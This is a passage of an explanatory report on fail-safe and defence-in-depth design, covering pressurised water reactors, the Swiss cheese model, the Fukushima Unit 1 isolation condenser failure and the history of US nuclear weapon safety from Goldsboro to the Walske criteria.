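# Fail-safe design of layered human and automated controls in high-consequence systems

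## Safeguards, operators and accidents: the basic terms

A high-consequence system is one in which a single accident can kill many people or contaminate a region. Nuclear reactors, nuclear weapons and airliners are the usual examples. Engineers protect such systems with several safeguards. A safeguard is any device, rule or person meant to stop a hazard from becoming harm. Some safeguards are automatic, such as a circuit that shuts down a reactor when pressure drops. Others depend on people, such as an operator who notices a wrong reading. Engineers also try to make these systems fail-safe, so that a specified kind of failure, such as a loss of power, puts the system into a state where it can remain without causing the harm the safeguards are meant to prevent.

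Most of the ideas in this field come from nuclear power, aviation and weapons engineering, and AI developers have recently borrowed some of them. The ideas are easiest to learn from a single example, and the pressurised water reactor is a good one because it combines a control system, an automatic shutdown, emergency cooling, human operators and a containment building.

### How a pressurised water reactor works

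A nuclear plant boils water to drive a turbine, as a coal plant does, but its heat comes from fission. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus into fragments that fly apart and heat the fuel. The split also releases more neutrons, which split more nuclei in a chain reaction. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) teaches the basics to its staff in its *Reactor Concepts (R-100) Training Course* (2017). The fuel consists of ceramic pellets inside metal tubes about 12 feet long, and water flows up between the tubes and carries the heat away. Control rods absorb neutrons to slow or stop the chain reaction.

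The water that touches the fuel never reaches the turbine. Large pumps, each moving about 100,000 gallons a minute, push it through the core and then through the tubes of a steam generator. Separate water on the outside of those tubes boils, and that steam turns the turbine. High pressure keeps the water in the core from boiling, so the plant uses a pressuriser, a tank with steam above and water below, to hold the pressure steady.

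The NRC's *Reactor Concepts Manual* describes what happens when the pressure drifts. If it rises, a spray of cooler water condenses some of the steam. If it keeps rising, relief valves open, then safety valves. If it falls, electric heaters boil more water into steam. If it falls past a set point, the protection system "trips" the reactor, inserting the control rods to stop the chain reaction. The spray and heaters belong to the control system, which keeps the plant near its normal state. The trip is an automatic shutdown for when control has not been enough.

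A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and give off heat as they decay. Wikipedia's *Residual Heat Removal System* puts this decay heat at 6.25% of full power immediately after shutdown. A plant that supplies 850 megawatts of electricity produces roughly 2,500 megawatts of heat, since it converts only about a third of its heat into electricity. Its decay heat just after shutdown is therefore about 160 megawatts, enough to boil away about 70 kilograms of water every second at atmospheric pressure.

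Decay heat drops steeply over the first hours and slowly after that. A worked example in the Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* has a maintenance crew, three days after shutdown, who want to take one of two heat exchangers out of service. They need to know how much heat the core still gives off. So they stop the cooling for a while, watch how fast the water warms, and calculate

$$\dot{Q} = m\,c_p\,\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta t}$$

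where $\dot{Q}$ is the decay heat, $m$ the mass of the water, $c_p$ its specific heat capacity, and $\Delta T$ the rise in temperature over the time $\Delta t$.

If nothing carries the heat away, the water boils off, the metal tubes overheat and the fuel melts. The safe state for a reactor is therefore off and cooled, and people or equipment have to keep up the cooling for days.

Once the reactor is shut down, warm water rising and cool water sinking can move enough heat out of the core without the main pumps, if the heat then has somewhere to go. A broken pipe is a harder case, because the water escapes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Safety Issues with Pressurized Water Reactors* (2008) describes the emergency response. Emergency pumps start automatically and inject water from a large outdoor tank, which runs dry in 30 to 45 minutes. The pumps then draw on a sump in the basement, where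 the spilled water has collected, and recirculate it. All of this takes electricity, which normally comes from the grid and, if the grid fails, from diesel generators on the site.

The containment building surrounds the fuel and the pipes and is meant to hold any radioactive material that escapes from them. Operators in the control room run the plant in normal times, follow written procedures when something goes wrong, and improvise when the procedures don't cover the situation.

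### Hazards, safeguards and environments

A hazard is anything that could cause harm. In the reactor, the hazard is the radioactive material in the fuel, together with the heat that can drive that material out.

An active safeguard needs power, a signal, a moving part or a human action at the moment of the emergency. An emergency pump, for example, needs a sensor that detects the leak, a circuit that starts the motor, current for the motor and water at the inlet, and it can't do its job if any of these is missing. A passive safeguard works through its structure, as the containment wall does, or through natural forces such as gravity. Some newer reactors also use passive emergency cooling. The system described in the NRC's *Passive Core Cooling System* relies on tanks of water that drain into the reactor under gravity or gas pressure.

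Passive safeguards can fail. A wall can crack, and a tank may need a valve to open before it can drain. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) notes that some passive systems tend to degrade gradually, whereas active ones can stop working suddenly. Gradual failure gives people time to respond, which is part of the advantage of passive systems.

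A system's normal environment is the set of conditions its designers expect in ordinary use, including start-up, maintenance and routine faults. An abnormal environment, such as a fire, crash or flood, lies outside normal use, but the system must still be safe in it. Abnormal environments are so dangerous because one event can both start the accident and disable the equipment for dealing with it.

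That happened at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan on 11 March 2011. According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, an earthquake cut the plant's supply from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded the main and backup power equipment and the systems that carried heat away. Units 1 and 2 went without power for more than nine days, and Units 3 and 4 for 14 days. The fuel melted in Units 1, 2 and 3. These were boiling water reactors, unlike the example here, but the physics of decay heat is the same. The automatic shutdown had worked, but the cooling failed because a single flood had reached nearly everything it depended on. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

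### Five levels of defence

Defence in depth means protecting against one hazard with several successive safeguards, so that no single failure causes the harm. The standard nuclear version, in the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), has five levels, each of which takes effect if the one before it fails. The last column below applies these levels to the example reactor.

| Level | Aim | Main means | Example |
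|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, good construction and operation | Thick margins in pipes, trained operators, clear displays |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control systems and surveillance | Pressuriser spray and heaters, alarms, regular tests |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Engineered safety features and accident procedures | Automatic shutdown, emergency pumps |
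| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Extra measures and accident management | Operators pump in fresh water from any source they can find |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a large release | Emergency response outside the plant | Sheltering, evacuation, food controls |

Levels are easy to confuse with barriers. The barriers are the physical things between the radioactive material and the public: the fuel pellet, the metal tube around it, the sealed cooling circuit and the containment. The NRC's course lists only the last three. The levels are what people and machines do to keep the barriers intact and, at Level 5, to protect the public after the barriers have failed.

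This scheme puts prevention first because once a plant has left its normal state, its behaviour and the effect of any countermeasure become harder to predict. The IAEA group also said that having several levels does not justify running the plant with one of them missing.

Layers also make reliability easier to verify statistically. If a plant has several independent levels, each needs only moderate reliability, which engineers can check against experience. A few hundred tests are enough to reveal that a pump fails once in a hundred starts, but engineers could never run enough tests to check a lone safeguard that must fail no more than once in a million demands. This advantage depends on the levels being independent, meaning that the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely. The group called independence a key element of the whole approach. In a few cases it is not achievable.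 For example, no later level can reliably cope with the sudden rupture of the reactor vessel, so designers rely instead on better materials, extra margin and frequent inspection.

The scheme began with three levels. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 led engineers to take severe accidents and emergency planning more seriously. In 2024 the IAEA found that the five levels are also valid for small modular reactors. It also reported that experience since 1996 had shown that the levels need to be more independent of one another.

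People appear at every level in the table. They design the pipes, test the alarms, write the accident procedures, improvise the cooling and order the evacuation. A tired or badly trained workforce weakens several layers at once, so it is misleading to draw "the operator" as one more layer beside the pumps and the containment.

### Active failures, latent failures and the Swiss cheese model

The best-known account of how layers fail came from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace his interest in error to an afternoon in the early 1970s when he was making tea while his cat howled for food and put a spoonful of cat food into the teapot. He noticed that the slip was not random, because he had been doing two similar tasks at once and had swapped a step between them. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, made the general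 point that the same circumstances can lead different people to make similar errors.

Reason divided failures by where and when they arise. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system: slips, lapses, mistakes and violations of procedure. For example, a reactor operator might close the wrong valve. The effects come quickly and usually do not last long. Latent failures are faults in design, training or maintenance that go unnoticed until an accident exposes them. Designers, builders, procedure writers and managers introduce them, often years earlier. Some, such as understaffing and time pressure, make errors more likely, while others leave a lasting weakness in a safeguard, such as an alarm that nobody trusts.

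James Reason later preferred the term "latent conditions", because a reasonable decision can also create a weakness. For example, a manager who moves money from one maintenance task to another may not have made a mistake.

The emergency cooling in the example reactor had a latent failure of this kind. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that the NRC identified a problem with the basement sump in September 1996. Water bursting from a broken pipe can strip off insulation and paint, and the debris can wash down and clog the sump just as the pumps begin to draw from it. A routine test with clean water would not reveal this problem, because the pumps would start and the flow would look right.

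Reason thought safety work should concentrate on latent conditions, because people can find and fix them before an accident, while the exact form of the next slip is hard to foresee. He thought some accidents could happen without a slip by someone at the controls. He also worried about taking the search for distant causes too far, and wrote in 1997 that this might already have happened.

The picture that made these ideas famous originated in the nuclear industry. In a pub in 1987, the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes on a napkin to represent the layers of defence in depth, and Reason added holes to them. Rob Lee, an Australian air safety investigator, later suggested the comparison with Swiss cheese. In the version Reason published in 2000, each slice is a safeguard and each hole is a weakness caused by an active failure or a latent condition. The holes open,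 close and move. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment and the hazard passes through them all.

### Why the holes line up

The drawing does not show why the holes line up, so a reader can easily assume that they are scattered at random in each slice and that an accident is a rare coincidence. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson objected, among other things, that the model assumes the barriers are independent and the holes line up by chance. She also called it a new version of an older theory in which accidents unfold like a row of falling dominoes.

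In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, Hopkins (2023) defended Reason's Swiss cheese model and rightly rejected the comparison with falling dominoes. A falling domino knocks over the next one, but when a slice fails in the model, the next is normally expected to hold. Hopkins accepted that real barriers often depend on one another, and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down all the rest, though he did not count this against the model. He also argued that major accidents happen because barriers that should have been in place were not, often for a small number of organisational reasons, rather than because something wildly improbable occurred. If so, multiplying small probabilities slice by slice gives the wrong picture of most disasters. Reason himself said that no experiment could refute the model and that he had never intended it as a scientific theory of that kind. It is useful for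 getting people to look beyond the last person who touched the controls, but to learn why several safeguards failed on the same day, an investigator has to look at what they had in common.

In the example reactor, many single causes could weaken more than one safeguard. A flood can reach the pumps and the generators together. According to the NRC, the system that removes decay heat after an ordinary shutdown is also part of the emergency cooling, so one fault in it weakens both. A cut in the maintenance budget can leave a valve stuck and an alarm broken. Operators can also undo what automated controls have done. At Three Mile Island, they misread the state of the reactor and cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically.

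*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses an example from AI safety to show why it matters whether safeguards fail independently. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail in the same conditions, all ten fail together one time in ten, and nine of them add nothing. Real systems fall somewhere between these figures, and the number of safeguards doesn't show where. The question for reactors, weapons and aircraft, and now for AI systems whose developers also rely on layers, is when human and automatic safeguards fail together and what design prevents it.

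## What it means for a control to fail safe

Engineers cannot prevent every failure, but they can often choose what a failure leads to. A control fails safe when a specified failure puts the system into a state that avoids a specified harm for as long as the system remains in that state. Calling a valve "fail-safe" therefore means little without stating the failure, the position the valve ends up in, and the harm that position prevents.

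The railway air brake is the classic example. In George Westinghouse's first version, of 1869, the driver sent compressed air down a pipe to apply the brakes, so a burst hose left the train without brakes. In his automatic brake, introduced a few years later, pressure in a pipe running the length of the train keeps the brakes off, and each carriage carries its own tank of compressed air. When the driver lets air out of the pipe, a valve on each carriage feeds air from the tank to the brakes. If a coupling snaps, the pipe tears open and both parts of the train brake. The failure is a loss of pressure in the pipe, the safe state is a stopped train, and the harm prevented is a runaway. Other failures can still disable the brake. If a train stands for hours with its compressor off, air can leak away until nothing holds the wheels, so crews also set handbrakes on parked trains.

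In a pressurised water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the current stops, the magnets release them and gravity drops them in within a few seconds, so a power cut ends the chain reaction without anyone having to act. A rod can still jam in a bent guide tube, and inserting rods is safe only if it lowers the reactor's power (at Chernobyl, the shutdown first raised it). The rods are fail-safe against a runaway chain reaction but not against decay heat.

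Fail-safe is easily confused with fail-operational and fail-secure. A fail-operational system keeps working after a failure. An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, so designers give its flight controls several computers, and if one fails the others keep working. A fail-secure lock stays locked when it fails. A vault lock should stay locked in a power cut to prevent theft, while a fire exit lock should release so that people are not trapped in a fire, so each lock is fail-safe against a different harm.

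Reliability is a separate property that measures how rarely a device fails, regardless of what happens when it does. A pump that starts 9,999 times out of 10,000 is very reliable, but if nothing else can cool the reactor core, the one failure is a disaster. A railway signal whose wiring breaks every month is unreliable, but it is fail-safe if it turns red each time.

### Failure on demand, spurious action and voting

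A safeguard can fail on demand, meaning it does not act when needed, or act spuriously, meaning it acts when not needed. Fail-safe design often turns the first kind of error into the second. Suppose a wire carries current during normal operation, and the reactor trips when the current stops. A break in the wire causes a needless trip, which everyone notices. If the wire carried current only in an emergency, a break would stay hidden until a trip was needed.

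The exchange is usually a good one, but spurious actions can do harm. A needless trip interrupts electricity generation, strains hot metal by cooling it quickly, and makes the plant depend on its backup cooling. Operators also learn to ignore real alarms after repeated false ones.

Engineers can reduce one or both errors by installing several channels and combining their outputs by vote. A channel is a complete chain from a sensor to a trip signal. Let $p$ be the chance that a channel fails to signal when the plant needs a trip, and $q$ the chance that it signals when the plant does not need one. Suppose both are 0.01 and the channels err independently.

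If either of two channels can trip the reactor, the system misses a real emergency only when both stay silent, with probability $p^2 = 0.0001$. But a false signal from either one is enough for a needless trip, and the chance of that is $1-(1-q)^2 = 0.0199$. If both channels must agree, the figures swap. With three channels and a rule that two must agree, the system errs only when at least two channels err together:

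$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 0.000298$$

The 3 counts the possible pairs. The same formula with $q$ in place of $p$ gives the chance of a needless trip.

| Rule for tripping | Failure on demand | Spurious action |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Either of two | about 0.0001 | about 0.02 |
| Both of two | about 0.02 | about 0.0001 |
| Any two of three | about 0.0003 | about 0.0003 |

Compared with either-of-two, two-of-three misses real emergencies three times as often but produces about 67 times fewer needless trips. This reduction matters because a plant has far more quiet hours than emergencies, so even an unlikely needless trip has many chances to occur. The third channel also lets technicians take one out of service for testing while the other two keep monitoring, although someone has to decide whether a signal from one of those two is enough to trip the reactor or both are required.

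All these figures rest on the assumptions that the channels fail independently and that tripping is the right action. If a single flood soaks every channel, the first assumption is false and the figures are useless. Voting makes a safeguard more likely to do what its designers intended, which doesn't help when the intended action is wrong for the situation.

### The isolation condenser at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1

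Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi had a safeguard that did the wrong thing in this sense. The unit was a boiling water reactor, in which steam from the core drives the turbine directly. If valves closed off the main steam pipes, two isolation condensers could take over the cooling. The American Nuclear Society's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes how such a condenser works. Steam rises from the reactor into a heat exchanger higher in the building, where cool water surrounding the exchanger condenses it, and the condensate flows back to the reactor. The circulation needs no pump. The surrounding water boils off, and someone has to refill it after about eight hours.

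The condenser pipes carried reactor steam out of the containment and back in. If a pipe broke outside, the reactor would lose cooling water and radioactive steam would escape past the containment. Each condenser therefore had four motor-driven valves that could seal it off. The supply and return pipes each had one valve inside the containment and one outside.

*Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS* (2011), a chapter of the interim report by Japan's government investigation committee, explains what made the valves close. Sensors at a bend in the pipe compared the pressure on the outside of the curve with that on the inside. Steam rushing towards a break would widen the difference. When the ratio passed three to one, a detection circuit switched off, its current stopped, and relays sent a close command to all the valves. A dead battery also stopped the current, so it produced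 the same signal as a broken pipe.

This design was sensible for the hazard it addressed, a leak outside the containment. A detection circuit that had lost control power could no longer warn of a pipe break, so the cautious response was to assume a break and seal the pipe. But sealing the pipe also stopped the condenser, which was acceptable only as long as something else could cool the core.

After the earthquake of 11 March 2011, both condensers started automatically at 14:52. Operators stopped them at 15:03. They then ran only condenser A, switching it on and off with the return-pipe valve outside the containment, which they last closed at 15:34. About three minutes later, the tsunami had knocked out the unit's power, including the batteries. The detection circuit lost its current, which triggered the signal to close.

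The government committee found no evidence that any condenser pipe had broken. The safeguard against leaks had acted spuriously and disabled a safeguard against overheating just when the pumped systems had stopped. The US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) calls the condenser's shutdown an unanticipated side effect of the fail-safe logic.

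### How the staff misjudged the condenser

When the power failed, the lamps that showed the valve positions went dark. The operators could not remember whether they had left the return valve open or closed, and nobody in the control room thought of the fail-safe closure. None of them had operated the condenser before that day. The Science Council of Japan's *Reflections and Lessons from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2017) reports what TEPCO, the plant's owner, told a working group about their training. In routine tests, operators had opened and closed the valves one at a time so that no steam would flow. TEPCO had never trained them for a loss of all AC and DC power.

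So they had little idea what a working condenser looked or sounded like. Senior colleagues had told some of them that steam would roar out of two vents in the reactor building's wall, but for more than two and a half hours no one thought to look for it.

Other evidence was available. At 16:42 a water gauge started working again and showed the level in the reactor falling by 60 centimetres in 14 minutes, before it went off the scale. At about 17:15 engineers in the site's emergency centre calculated that the top of the fuel would be exposed within an hour. The government committee thought they should have realized from this that the condenser was not cooling the core, but no one at the site or at TEPCO's headquarters did. At 17:50 operators who had gone to check the condenser's tank turned back at the door of the reactor building because of high radiation.

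At 18:18 some of the lamps came on again, perhaps because wet batteries had dried. They showed that both of condenser A's outer valves were closed. The operators knew that one should have been open, and they finally suspected the fail-safe logic. They opened both valves and went outside to look for steam, but the building hid the vents from where they stood. They saw a little steam above the roof and then none. They feared that the tank was running dry and that hot steam might burst the pipes, so they closed the return valve at 18:25.

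Staff at the emergency centre heard that the valves had been opened and assumed that the condenser was running. Nobody there asked how long the valves had been closed, and the staff did not register that they were later closed again. They were more worried about Unit 2, where a pump driven by the reactor's own steam was cooling the core but no instrument showed it. That pump ran for almost three days. For much of the first evening, the staff believed that Unit 1, which had no cooling, was safer than Unit 2.

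According to the National Research Council, the operators were convinced by about 18:30 that the condenser had failed, but the emergency centre did not fully understand this until about 23:50. The delay affected the response because the operators needed batteries from the centre to open relief valves and lower the reactor's pressure before they could pump in water with a diesel fire pump. The centre did not act on their request for several hours. TEPCO later estimated that fuel damage had begun at about 18:50, so much of the opportunity to limit it had gone by the time the centre acted.

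### Where the investigators disagree

A valve ordered to close might not close. The outer valves had battery-powered motors, the inner ones ran on AC, and a valve needed up to 20 or 30 seconds to close. If a motor lost power before the detection circuit did, its valve did not move, or stuck half-open if it was already closing. Each valve's final position therefore depended on which electrical panel the water reached first.

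The government committee concluded that condenser A's inner valves had closed most of the way and that almost all cooling was lost. Its best evidence was that the tank was still about 65% full seven months later, compared with a normal level of 80%. Hours of effective cooling would have boiled off much more water. A separate commission appointed by Japan's parliament, the Diet, disputed the explanation because it saw no scenario in which AC power could have outlasted the batteries for long enough to close the inner valves.

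Japan's new nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, tested that objection against the wiring and the flood marks in its *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014). It found a workable scenario in which water in the basement disabled the panel feeding the detection circuit while an AC supply on another floor still ran. The regulator judged that the outer supply valves of both condensers had closed. Condenser B's inner valves had probably stayed open, because recorded data showed that their AC supply had already failed. The regulator could not determine the position of condenser A's inner valves, but added that even if the valves were partly open, hydrogen from the damaged core might have collected in the condenser's tubes and blocked heat transfer. The dispute is therefore about why condenser A did so little after the tsunami, and settling it will probably require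 inspecting the valves inside the containment.

The Science Council of Japan's group pointed out that if condenser B's inner valves were open, operators might have been able to start it by connecting a portable battery to the outer ones.

Investigators also disagree about why the operators stopped both condensers before the tsunami. TEPCO says they did so because the reactor was cooling faster than the permitted 55°C an hour. The Diet commission reported that several operators had said they were checking for a leak because pressure was dropping so quickly. The Nuclear Regulation Authority asked for the interview records, but the parliamentary library refused to provide them, and the authority left the question open.

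### When no single state is safe

A fail-safe state is safe only against a specific hazard. Closing the condenser's pipes protected Unit 1 from a leak but exposed it to overheating, and leaving them open would have reversed those risks.

One response is to let a valve stay where it is when power fails, which engineers call "fail-as-is". The Science Council of Japan's group wrote that the steam-driven cooling in Units 2 to 6 worked this way, and estimated that the same design in Unit 1 could have delayed the meltdown by about eight hours. That estimate looks optimistic, because the operators had closed the return valve at 15:34 and it would have stayed closed until someone opened it by hand or power returned at 18:18. The inner valves would still have been open, however, so the condenser might have started when power returned, about half an hour before the fuel damage that TEPCO estimated.

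The National Research Council explains Unit 2's long survival differently. The flood apparently cut power to the valve motors before the protective logic could close the valves, so they stayed open. If that is right, Unit 2 owed its three days of cooling partly to luck, and its survival is weak evidence for the fail-as-is design.

Designers can also give the circuit separate signals for "pipe broken" and "no power", so that they can choose a different response to each. This adds parts that can fail, and designers still have to decide what the circuit should do when it cannot tell whether the pipe is broken. They have to compare how likely each hazard is, how soon it causes harm, and whether anyone can reverse the action later. After the tsunami, the unbroken pipe posed little risk, while the core could last only a few hours without cooling.

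The safe response to a failure may change within seconds as an operation proceeds. Before each take-off, an airliner's crew works out a decision speed. If an engine fails below that speed, they brake. Above it, they continue the take-off on the remaining engine because too little runway is left to stop.

Where neither stopping nor staying put is acceptable, designers use fail-operational design and try to keep the control working. They duplicate its power supply and put the copies where one event cannot reach them all. At Unit 1, a panel on the ground floor of the control building stayed dry while related panels in the basement flooded. Designers can also give people a way to intervene. According to the American Nuclear Society, workers can move valves outside the containment by hand when the valve motors have no power. The inner valves had handwheels too, but workers would have had to enter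 the containment to reach them.

To intervene, operators also need to know which state a failure produces. With a line in the emergency procedure, Unit 1's operators could have known that a loss of control power closes the condenser valves. Instead, they worked it out from two green lamps more than two and a half hours after the power failed.

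## Safety without predicting the accident: how US nuclear weapons are designed

The designers of Unit 1's condenser valves had foreseen the failure that closed them, but not the accident in which it happened. Designers of nuclear weapons face a harder version of this problem. A bomb can burn, sink, fall from an aircraft or be crushed under wreckage among live wires, possibly several of these at once, and nobody can list every combination. Starting in the late 1960s, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the electrical and safety systems of US nuclear weapons, worked out how to keep a weapon safe without such a list.

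Designers also had to keep the weapon usable. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, sets out what insiders call the "always/never rule": a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never in any other circumstances. These requirements conflict because every safety device added to the firing circuit is another part that can stick and prevent an authorised detonation. If a switch sticks once in a thousand times, one weapon in a thousand will be a dud. A dud defeats the weapon's purpose, whereas a needless reactor trip only interrupts some electricity generation.

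The armed services therefore tended to see each new device as a threat to reliability. In the late 1950s Sandia proposed switches for missile warheads that would respond only to the conditions of flight. The Army objected that an extra switch would make the warheads less reliable, according to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. It did not help that Sandia's managers called the devices "goofproofers". Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel, as William Stevens, a former Sandia safety official, recounts in a history released by the National Security Archive (2022).

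### From removable cores to sealed weapons

The first atomic bombs had a simpler safeguard. Crews kept the capsule of nuclear material apart from the bomb and inserted it shortly before use, often in flight. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, call this the ultimate in safety, because the weapon did not physically exist until someone assembled it. A crash could set off the bomb's conventional explosive, but it could not cause a nuclear explosion unless the capsule had been inserted.

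In the late 1950s the United States moved to sealed weapons, with the nuclear material already inside. These needed less maintenance, were ready for immediate use, and could go on missiles, where nobody could insert a nuclear capsule during flight. Safety now depended on switches that kept electricity away from the detonators.

Officials expressed great confidence in the switches. A briefing officer told President Eisenhower in 1958 that the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation, given proper controls, "approaches zero". The briefing document appears in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), along with a 1959 Sandia study that described nuclear safety as a matter of "playing percentages". Weaver cites another early study that put the risk for a weapon in storage at one in 10 million over its lifetime. For weapons loaded on aircraft,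 it estimated a one-in-five chance each decade that a hydrogen bomb would go off, and treated an atomic bomb going off as certain.

### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The aircraft was on airborne alert, a programme that kept armed bombers in the air around the clock. As it broke up, two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out, each with an explosive yield of about four megatons.

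*The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a 1987 Sandia review that explains what happened inside the bombs. Each bomb contained a generator with a safety pin that came out only when pulled sideways. The crew could remove the pin in flight by pulling a cord that ran to the cockpit. They also controlled a "ready/safe" switch, which had to be set to "ready" before the bomb could fire.

The breakup twisted the bomb bay and pulled the pin from one of the bombs. As that bomb fell away, a cable came out and the generator supplied power. Pressure switches operated, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire. The signal went no further because the ready/safe switch was still set to "safe".

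Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, reviewed the case in a 1969 memo. He counted four safety mechanisms on the bomb and found that the breakup and the fall had damaged or activated three. He wrote that only one "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. MTPR (2013), a public radio station in Montana, also quotes his judgment that this model of bomb was not safe enough for airborne alert.

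The other bomb's parachute did not open, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery and it was much further from a nuclear explosion. But investigators found that the impact had turned the indicator drum of its ready/safe switch to "armed", though it had also damaged the contacts the bomb needed to fire. A crash could evidently move the same kind of switch that had saved the first bomb.

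The four safeguards gave much less protection than their number suggests, although the last of them held. Once the pin was out, most of the arming steps depended on a single event, the bomb's release from an aircraft, and they followed one another as designed. The last safeguard was the ready/safe switch. Sandia engineers said in an internal film that crews or faults had operated such switches by mistake in some 30 other incidents. A small motor turned the switch when it received 28 volts from the aircraft, so a short circuit could operate it, as could a crew member who bumped the control or played with it when bored. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told a meeting in 1963 that a nuclear explosion had been avoided only because two wires had not crossed.

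### Accidents that imitate an order

The Goldsboro accident exposed a flaw in this approach. The bomb's sensors detected the conditions of a bombing run, which an accidental drop also produces. Plummer and Greenwood list among the lessons of the 1950s and 1960s that accidents frequently resemble the way a crew would deliver the weapon. More sensors of the same kind would not have helped, because they would all have detected a real fall. The ready/safe switch had a related weakness because it responded to the aircraft's ordinary supply voltage, which many wires could deliver if damaged.

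Accidents also combined conditions that designers had considered one at a time. On 8 December 1964, at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana, the jet blast from one bomber helped push another off an icy taxiway. The second bomber struck a concrete manhole box and caught fire with five nuclear weapons on board, and parts of all five burned. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, notes that the weapons went through extreme cold and then intense heat, a sequence their designers had not anticipated.

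Engineers had tried to calculate how a weapon would behave in a fire. They assumed that melting solder would break the circuits and that a short circuit to ground would leave the weapon a dud. Nobody had checked these assumptions, but the engineers used them to build increasingly sophisticated computer models and fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of failures that can lead to an accident. They used these to calculate the probability of a detonation.

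In 1968 Jack Howard, Sandia's executive vice president, set up an independent safety group, which began testing components in fires and other severe conditions. The results shocked even the safety engineers. Circuit boards melted and shorted to other parts of the weapon. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and an impact or a stray signal could force a switch closed. A short circuit to ground did not reliably make the weapon a dud and sometimes caused further, unpredictable damage. Plummer and Greenwood wrote that engineers had been counting on accident damage, such as charred insulation and melted solder, to act as a safety device.

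The group showed the burned boards to Sandia managers and visiting officials. Weaver calls the evidence indisputable and says a new design plan followed within two years. But Stevens remembered Pentagon officials reacting angrily to the "Burned-Board Briefing" because they took it as a challenge to their management of the weapons.

### The Walske criteria

By the late 1960s, agencies were quoting probabilities of accidental detonation that no one could compare, because the figures could be for one weapon or all of them, and for a year or a lifetime. Some analysts also lowered their figures by factoring in how unlikely an accident was.

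In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, set a common standard for weapons that have not yet received the signal that prepares them for arming. In normal environments, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion per weapon over its lifetime. In abnormal environments, it must not exceed one in a million per accident or exposure. The second limit applies once an accident has happened, so factors that make accidents less likely, such as careful pilots or good weather, do not count toward meeting it.

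For a stockpile of 10,000 weapons, the normal limit allows a chance of at most about one in 100,000 that any of them will detonate over their lifetimes. Under a separate criterion, if something such as a bullet sets off the conventional explosive at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million.

Walske's definitions also eased the conflict between "always" and "never". Under them, a weapon must keep its full reliability in normal environments, but in abnormal environments it only has to remain safe. Designers can therefore let a fire disable the weapon.

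Proving that a weapon met these limits was another matter. US weapons were involved in 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, and none produced a nuclear explosion. Suppose that each accident had carried a 2% chance of one, which is 20,000 times Walske's limit. The chance of getting through all 32 would still have been

$$0.98^{32} \approx 0.52$$

so a clean record is what one would expect slightly more often than not, even from weapons that dangerous. To show with 95% confidence that the true risk was below one in a million, engineers would need about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion. The actual evidence was weaker than 32 accidents suggests, because several involved bombs with no nuclear capsule inside, and the next accident might resemble none of them.

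Deliberate testing cannot show that weapons meet the criteria. Each test destroys hardware, and Wolfgang estimates that verifying a probability of one in a million would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than anyone would make for the weapons themselves. Drell, Foster and Townes told Congress in *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1990) that it was "physically impossible" to confirm such figures for every contingency. The criteria are therefore targets, not measured risks, and engineers rely on component tests and arguments about design to support the claim that weapons meet them.

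In the mid-1970s a formal review found that analysts could not show how unsafe a given weapon was. According to a Sandia history summarised by the National Security Archive, senior officials nevertheless decided that because no weapon had gone off by accident, they could do more studies and improve the stockpile gradually.

### The four principles of Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety

Sandia developed its alternative, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, by 1972. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) describes the goal as "assured safety", meaning the weapon should stay safe in any accident, including one its designers never considered. Designers try to achieve this by controlling the order in which parts fail. Electricity must not reach the parts that cause a detonation until at least one of those parts is permanently ruined. If the parts fail in that order, the weapon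 stays safe whether the heat comes from jet fuel or a burning truck.

Under the principle of isolation, designers put the critical parts in an exclusion region, a space enclosed by a barrier that keeps out electricity and other energy that could set them off. A perfect barrier would also block the proper arming signals and make the weapon useless, so the barrier needs a gateway for them. The gateway is a strong link, a mechanical switch that withstands shock, fire and high voltage up to specified levels.

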